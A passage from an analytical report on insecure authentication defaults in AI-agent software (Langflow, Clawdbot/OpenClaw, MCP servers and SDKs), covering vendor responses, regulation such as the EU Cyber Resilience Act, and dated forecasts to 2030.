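Upgrading to 1.13 can lock operators out because, under automatic login, Langflow often generated a password for the superuser account without showing it to anyone. Langflow tells operators to set a new password before they upgrade. Those who forget can recover the account only by temporarily turning automatic login back on, and some may leave it on.

The new default also doesn't override an operator's own configuration, so automatic login stays on after the upgrade if the configuration file explicitly turns it on. Turning it off prevents new anonymous sessions but does not cancel existing sessions or API keys, so an intruder who created a key can keep using it. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys stored there for AI models and databases.

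Official Langflow releases come from a copy of the code in which the developers have turned automatic login off, so people who build Langflow from the ordinary development code may still get automatic login by default. Version 1.13 still accepts requests from any website unless the operator restricts them.

Nobody seems to have published a scan since the release, so it is unknown how many servers have upgraded or require a login.

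### Clawdbot before and after the warnings

Clawdbot can read its owner's messages, send replies and run commands on the owner's machine. Its central program, the gateway, accepts connections from the owner's apps and controls the assistant. In late January 2026 Itamar Golan, who had sold the company Prompt Security the year before, warned on X that thousands of Clawdbots were running on rented servers with open ports and "zero authentication". VentureBeat repeated the warning.

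The project's defaults were safer than this suggests. Clawdbot's *fix: require gateway auth by default*, a change to the program's code and documentation, shows that the gateway previously listened only on localhost by default and refused to start on any other address without a token or password. This resembles Redis's protected mode. The code contradicts OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, a third-party guide, which claims that the gateway listens on all interfaces by default. Earlier versions may have been less strict.

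The weakness was that local connections needed no login unless the operator set one up. The setup wizard had begun to create a token automatically, but if the operator skipped the wizard, any program on the machine could connect to the gateway and change the assistant's settings.

An operator could also expose this local weakness to remote visitors by putting a reverse proxy on the same machine, because outside visitors then appear to be local. The gateway already had a check meant to refuse such visitors, though older installations may have lacked it. Other servers with open ports probably required a token. Golan's warning about exposure is therefore plausible, but an open port does not prove that a gateway had no login.

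After the change, the gateway required a token or password even for local connections, and refused all connections if the operator had set neither. The only exception was for users verified by Tailscale, a private-network service. The change came after version 2026.1.24-3 and still used the name Clawdbot, which the project dropped on 27 January after a trademark request from Anthropic. It therefore probably dates from the same few days as the warnings, but could have come slightly before them.

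### The claim that Clawdbot ran on MCP

According to Clawdbot's documentation, apps connect to its gateway over a WebSocket and send the gateway's own commands, such as those for posting a chat message or applying new settings. The gateway also has its own login settings, which its developers could change without any change to MCP. VentureBeat, by contrast, wrote that Clawdbot "runs entirely on MCP" and used it as an example of the danger of optional login in that protocol.

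VentureBeat supported the warning with a scan by the security company Knostic, which found 1,862 open MCP servers, but that figure does not measure Clawdbot installations. An assistant may well use MCP tools, and a careless owner may expose those too, but a gateway without a login would be just as dangerous if MCP did not exist.

### Exceptions to the new login rule

OpenClaw's developers later made the opt-out more explicit. Under OpenClaw's *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, an operator who wants no login has to choose a mode called "none" and can no longer just leave the setting blank. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) lists a further change, dated 10 March 2026. If a gateway's configuration points to a password or token stored elsewhere and the gateway can't find it, the gateway now refuses access.

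The change to OpenClaw's default took months to cover every route into the program. Until version 2026.3.23, local programs could reach the gateway's canvas feature without a login, according to OSV. Until version 2026.4.22, anyone who could reach the gateway could read some of its control page settings, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* (2026).

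Operators also have ordinary reasons to loosen the network default. In a Docker container, localhost refers to the container itself, so with Docker's usual networking the owner can't reach the gateway from outside the container. OpenClaw suggests either sharing the host's network or listening on all interfaces. Listening on all interfaces makes the login the main barrier if the port is open to the internet.

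Meta Intelligence reports that the security company CrowdStrike found more than 42,000 public installations, 93.4% of which had flaws that could let someone bypass authentication. This is the only available count, and it doesn't show how many installations lacked a login, because an outdated version may have such a flaw even if its owner set a strong password.

### From warning to default change

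The delays differ greatly, even allowing for the uncertain dates:

| | Langflow | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning about the default | 2 April 2026 | Late January 2026 |
| First patch | By 2 July, at most 91 days later, but incomplete | The default change itself |
| Default change | 22 October, 203 days later | Probably within days of the warning |

Langflow's delay is 533 days counting from Censys's May 2025 advisory, which concerned a different flaw but showed that exposed servers were a problem. It is 79 days counting from CISA's August listing.

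OpenClaw risked breaking much less by changing its default, because its wizard already gave new users a token and its gateway already required one on public addresses. Langflow had built its first-run experience around having no password, and many existing users did not know the password to their own account. This probably explains part of the difference, though it doesn't explain why the change came no sooner for new Langflow installations than for old ones.

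Public warnings may have prompted OpenClaw's change, but the timing is the only evidence. For Langflow, attacks clearly led to patches for individual flaws. Their effect on the default is less certain, because the developers had apparently promised to change it before IBM's July bulletin, though attacks may have brought the date forward. Until then, much of the response to the danger of automatic login was warnings in the documentation, which left the decision to operators.

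Operators showed little sign of responding. Only a quarter of the servers Censys found in 2025 were known to have the patch, and the number of exposed servers later grew sixfold. Some of that growth came from new operators drawn by Langflow's popularity, as happened with the open databases.

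## Who can harden agent protocols, and a dated forecast

Langflow and OpenClaw each had one team that could change an unsafe default by releasing a new version. MCP's defaults depend on the specification, the SDKs, the AI applications and the companies that host servers, so nobody can change them all at once. Application makers could have the quickest effect on whether remote servers require a login, but as of early December 2026 Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise all accept servers that don't require one.

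### What the main AI applications accept

Anthropic documents three ways for Claude to connect to a remote server: OAuth, a fixed credential that an organization enters once, and no authentication, where the server accepts requests from anyone who has its URL. Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, also offers a "No authentication" option, according to Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store*. ChatGPT's directory accepts servers that use no login, OAuth or a mixture of the two, but not servers that check an API key, according to Alpic's guide for developers. An operator whose server checks a key can therefore qualify by adding OAuth or, with less work, by removing the key.

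The directories' written rules set requirements for a login only if the server has one. Anthropic tells applicants that remote servers which "require authentication must use secure OAuth 2.0". OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* have a similar condition: "If your MCP server requires authentication, the flow must be transparent and explicit."

Anthropic and OpenAI are stricter about other things. Anthropic scans every submission automatically and rejects any tool that combines requests to read data with requests to change it. Connectors that pass get a "Community" label by default, and reviewers test each tool only when a connector is being considered for the "Verified" label. OpenAI accepts submissions only from people and organizations whose identity it has verified.

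Google's rules for Gemini Enterprise cover any custom server a customer adds, whether or not it is in a directory. The server must use HTTPS, and the old HTTP+SSE transport doesn't work. An administrator first has to lift a policy that blocks custom MCP servers, and every imported tool starts switched off. The assistant asks the user before each call unless the server marked the tool as read-only. But PKCE, which MCP requires clients to use, is an optional checkbox.

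A rule against servers without a login would be easy to add to these checks, but Claude's directory lists only a small share of live servers, and users can add others by URL. A rule in the application would also cover servers added by URL.

Application makers also have less to gain from refusing servers without a login than browser makers had from warning about HTTP. Chrome's warning protects the person using Chrome, but a server without a login mainly endangers its operator and the people whose data it holds. Refusing to connect to it would do little for users of Claude or ChatGPT, who might lose access to a useful public catalogue.

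### SDK maintainers, the registry and hosting companies

SDK maintainers can release changes at the same time when they have a shared date. The four SDKs then in the top tier (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the July 2026 revision on the day it was released, after a ten-week test period. The Ruby SDK has since joined that tier, according to Model Context Protocol. The advisories about DNS rebinding in six SDKs had no shared date and came out over eight months.

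A new rule could make security fixes more uniform. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project's test suite covers it. The project also uses that suite to score its official SDKs. If the maintainers made the `Host` check a requirement, an SDK that skipped it would presumably fail a public test.

The official registry could test whether each remote server requires a login and show users the result, as Padilla recommends for MCP directories. This would help people choose a server, but strangers could still connect directly to one that doesn't require a login.

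Hosting companies have more direct control. Padilla lists Vercel, Railway, Fly.io, Render and Hugging Face Spaces among the platforms that give a server a public address without requiring a login. They could require a login for every new MCP server, as Smithery does, and let customers turn it off. The July revision makes this easier because each request now has to name its MCP method in a header. According to Model Context Protocol, gateways can use these headers to decide which requests to allow, so a host doesn't have to read the messages themselves.

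### The twelve-month rule

MCP's maintainers used to retire features case by case. They added request batching in March 2025 and removed it that June with no warning period. They also deprecated HTTP+SSE without setting a removal date. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that use MCP described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt".

Model Context Protocol then published a policy that requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This period starts when the maintainers release the revision that marks the feature as deprecated. Once it ends, the Core Maintainers may remove the feature in the next revision without another formal proposal, but they can also keep it for much longer.

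According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove Dynamic Client Registration in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. If they release a revision just before that date, they must keep the feature until the next one. That could add several months, since revisions have so far come about three to eight months apart.

The year gives developers useful warning. The main SDKs must mark a deprecated feature in their code and should display a warning when a program uses it, so the news reaches people who never read the specification. The maintainers chose twelve months to cover two six-month release cycles, one for SDKs to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it. But a developer who rarely upgrades could skip the versions that contain the warning, and a program built without an official SDK may not show one.

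Attackers can also use that year to exploit the feature. The maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days if the feature has a published security advisory or known attacks, and it cannot be fixed in place. The flaw Zhou and colleagues found in most servers with Dynamic Client Registration probably would not qualify, since operators can restrict the callback addresses they accept.

The older HTTP+SSE transport has a different timetable. The maintainers promised in the July release notes to keep it for a year, but the policy and the list of deprecated features allow removal three months after the policy became final. The maintainers may therefore be free to drop it from the next revision, well before July 2027. Gemini Enterprise already rejects it.

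A feature can stay in use after it is removed from the specification, because an SDK may still support an older revision that includes it and existing servers can keep using it. The project also has no shared data on how widely people use each feature, which makes it hard to follow Thaler's advice to wait until use of an old version has fallen below a set level.

The twelve-month rule does not cover the SDKs' own interfaces or the registry's policies, so SDK maintainers could make new servers safer without waiting a year. It is less clear how much notice maintainers must give before making an existing requirement stricter, such as by changing a SHOULD to a MUST. The policy covers "normative behavioral requirements", so they could treat the older, looser rule as a feature to deprecate, but the policy is not explicit about this.

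### Advice from the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026 (NSA, 2026). *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that authorization is optional and that many implementations "omit authentication entirely". It compares MCP to early web protocols that spread before their security was well defined.

The NSA advises organizations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers that need no login, run outdated software or lack approval. It also recommends restricting what each tool can access, keeping detailed logs and choosing servers that are still maintained. For private data, it prefers servers that run locally, which avoids exposing them to the internet. A local HTTP server still needs protection from DNS rebinding.

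None of this advice is binding. A government department or bank could make it more effective by requiring suppliers to follow it, but there is no evidence yet that any has. The guidance also came too late to influence the July revision much, because the maintainers locked the release candidate on 21 May, one day after the NSA's announcement.

### The EU's secure-default duty

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, hardware and software sold in the EU must come with a secure default configuration, unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer who has agreed otherwise. Manufacturers must also protect products against unauthorized access by appropriate means, such as authentication. The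 maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's requirements for open-source software depend on who supplies it and why. A developer who publishes an MCP server for free, outside any commercial activity, has no duties as a manufacturer. An organization that supports open-source software intended for commercial use can count as a "steward". A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't fine it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, might be a steward. A company that sells an AI application containing an MCP SDK is responsible for the finished product and must take care that the open-source parts don't make it insecure.

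The Act is therefore more likely to affect SDKs than public servers. Companies that need safe products by December 2027 have a reason to ask SDK maintainers for safe defaults, or to contribute the code themselves. A remote MCP server offered only as an online service will often be outside the Act, unless it is a necessary part of a product from the same manufacturer. Products on sale before the deadline are exempt from the secure-default duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, so the Act will do little to secure products already in use.

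Even for products the Act covers, "secure by default" does not necessarily mean requiring a login. Manufacturers have to assess the risks of their own product, and the maker of a public weather tool could reasonably conclude that it needs no login.

### Fast growth and short-lived servers

Anthropic reported in July that monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs had quadrupled during 2026. Downloads don't measure the number of servers, but if that number also quadrupled in a year and no servers closed, three out of four would be new. In the decline model, the insecure share would then depend mainly on the defaults of new servers. At Amazon, new virtual machines took much longer to outnumber old ones.

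The share of servers that stopped responding between Padilla's July scans is a poor estimate of how many servers operators retire. Of the 464 servers in the first scan, 41.6% no longer responded three days later, and the second scan found only 25 that the first had not. Either the number of servers fell by more than a third in three days, which is hard to believe during such rapid growth, or many of them were only temporarily unavailable. Padilla mentions restarts and developers' laptops going offline as possible reasons.

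The servers that most need fixing may last longest. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical, nine (22%) disappeared, compared with about 43% of the rest. Padilla suggests the critical ones support work that people rely on. If so, natural turnover would remove them more slowly than harmless test servers, and average security would improve faster than the danger declined.

### Servers that change after a review

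A directory can check a server's login when the server is submitted, but the server may change afterwards. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the names and identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. About nine in ten of those servers had rewritten their description, which is often harmless.

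A change of host is more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Most were probably ordinary migrations, but people who had already installed the servers received no notice, and the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. It also keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and treat a new host as a breaking change that needs the user's consent.

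Among servers that changed at all, at least half did so on the day their first version appeared, so an admission rule about login would need repeated checks. Anthropic says it reviews listed software on an ongoing basis, but does not say how often. Popularity can't replace such checks, since Kraishan found no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of security findings.

### AI-written migrations and faster discovery of flaws

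AI could make breaking changes less disruptive. API Evangelist (2026) discusses a suggestion that an AI agent can adapt to a changed tool much as a person adapts to a redesigned website, and concludes that the answer isn't a simple yes or no. The suggestion is most plausible for tool names and descriptions, which the model reads. Login and `Host` checks run in ordinary code before a tool responds, so the model can't use reasoning to get around a client that rejects a login because the issuer is missing.

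AI coding tools can also help by adding a login or moving a server to a new SDK. That would make migration less work, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on MCP. The work involved was also only part of the problem in earlier migrations, since many of Amazon's customers left the old metadata service on even when none of their programs seemed to need it. A coding tool doesn't help when an operator has forgotten about a server, and it may copy unsafe settings from old examples when it writes a new server.

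Researchers are also finding flaws quickly. Padilla, working alone with automated tests, reported 68 vulnerabilities in about ten weeks. Some developers fixed theirs within 24 hours. Others didn't respond for weeks, and some had abandoned the code while their servers kept running. Faster discovery therefore puts most pressure on maintainers who are still active. It also makes the MCP maintainers more likely to have grounds to use the 90-day removal route.

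### Forecasts to the end of 2030

The probabilities below are this report's estimates, based on the earlier migrations and the rules in force in early December 2026. Each refers to 31 December of the year shown.

| Event | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every top-tier SDK refuses a false `Host` by default on localhost servers | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| An MCP revision requires clients to reject login responses without an issuer | 40% | 65% | 80% |
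| An MCP revision removes Dynamic Client Registration | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| An MCP revision requires a login on every remote server | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini Enterprise refuses servers without a login unless someone overrides the rule | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| The TypeScript or Python SDK refuses remote requests until the developer sets up a login or declares the server public | 10% | 25% | 40% |
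| Fewer than 10% of remote servers offer their tools without authentication | 3% | 8% | 25% |

The next table shows how to check the forecasts. One unexpected result can't disprove a probability, but the results in the last column would mean the reasoning behind it was probably wrong.

| Forecast | Closest earlier case | Likely lever | Indicator | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
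| Rebinding protection | Redis's protected mode | Vendor default, backed by a conformance test | How a new localhost server built with each SDK responds to a false `Host` | A top-tier SDK still accepts the request at the end of 2028 |
| Mandatory issuer | Chrome's Private Network Access | Breaking change | The current specification, and the share of authorization servers that advertise issuer support | Clients may still proceed without an issuer at the end of 2028 |
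| Removal of Dynamic Client Registration | Browsers' removal of TLS 1.0 | Breaking change, once the main clients have moved | The "Removed" section of MCP's list of deprecated features | The maintainers remove it in 2027, or still keep it at the end of 2030 |
| Required login | Amazon's session tokens | Defaults set by SDKs and hosting companies | A repeat of the survey by Zhou and colleagues, with the same sources and definition | The specification requires login by the end of 2030, or the open share falls below 10% by the end of 2028 |

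**Rebinding protection** is the safest forecast because several SDKs have already changed their defaults, and the check rarely interferes with a localhost server. The main doubt is whether every top-tier SDK will cover every standard way of building such a server. Existing servers will take longer to change. If nearly all of them were unprotected in December 2025 and the share halved every year, about an eighth would still be unprotected three years later. At the slower pace of the earlier machine migrations, half would be. There is therefore only about a 20% chance that fewer than 10% of popular local HTTP servers will accept a false `Host` by the end of 2028.

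The maintainers have said they support **a mandatory issuer**, but it depends on software they don't control. Chrome's first design for local devices had the same weakness. Authorization servers are easier to update than old printers because many belong to companies with paid staff. Some already send the issuer, and OpenAI tells developers how to advertise this support to ChatGPT. But a client that rejected every response without an issuer would cut its users off from any service that had not yet updated, so the maintainers may wait longer than they intended before requiring it.

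Dynamic Client Registration will probably remain in MCP after the first date it could be removed. Claude and ChatGPT both prefer metadata documents but still support the older method, and Claude normally falls back to it unless the authorization server advertises two particular settings. Busy services have a reason to switch because Claude creates a new registration for every fresh connection, so they can accumulate a very large number of registered clients. Browser makers removed TLS 1.0 only after most connections had switched to newer versions, and MCP's maintainers can wait too. Removal in 2027 is even less likely because it would require a revision between 28 July and the end of that year.

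The specification is unlikely to require a login, since its maintainers have kept login optional in every revision. An SDK default that makes developers choose whether to require one, like Redis's protected mode, is more plausible because it would leave public catalogues working.

The 40.55% share of open servers found by Zhou and colleagues would have to halve about twice to reach 10%. It would get there by about mid-2028 at the pace of web traffic and mid-2032 at the pace of the machine migrations. The share might never fall that far if more than a tenth of new servers are deliberately public. A large theft of customer data through an open MCP server would raise the chances of a safer SDK default or a client rule more than the chances of other changes, because the companies and maintainers responsible could act without waiting for a new version of the protocol.
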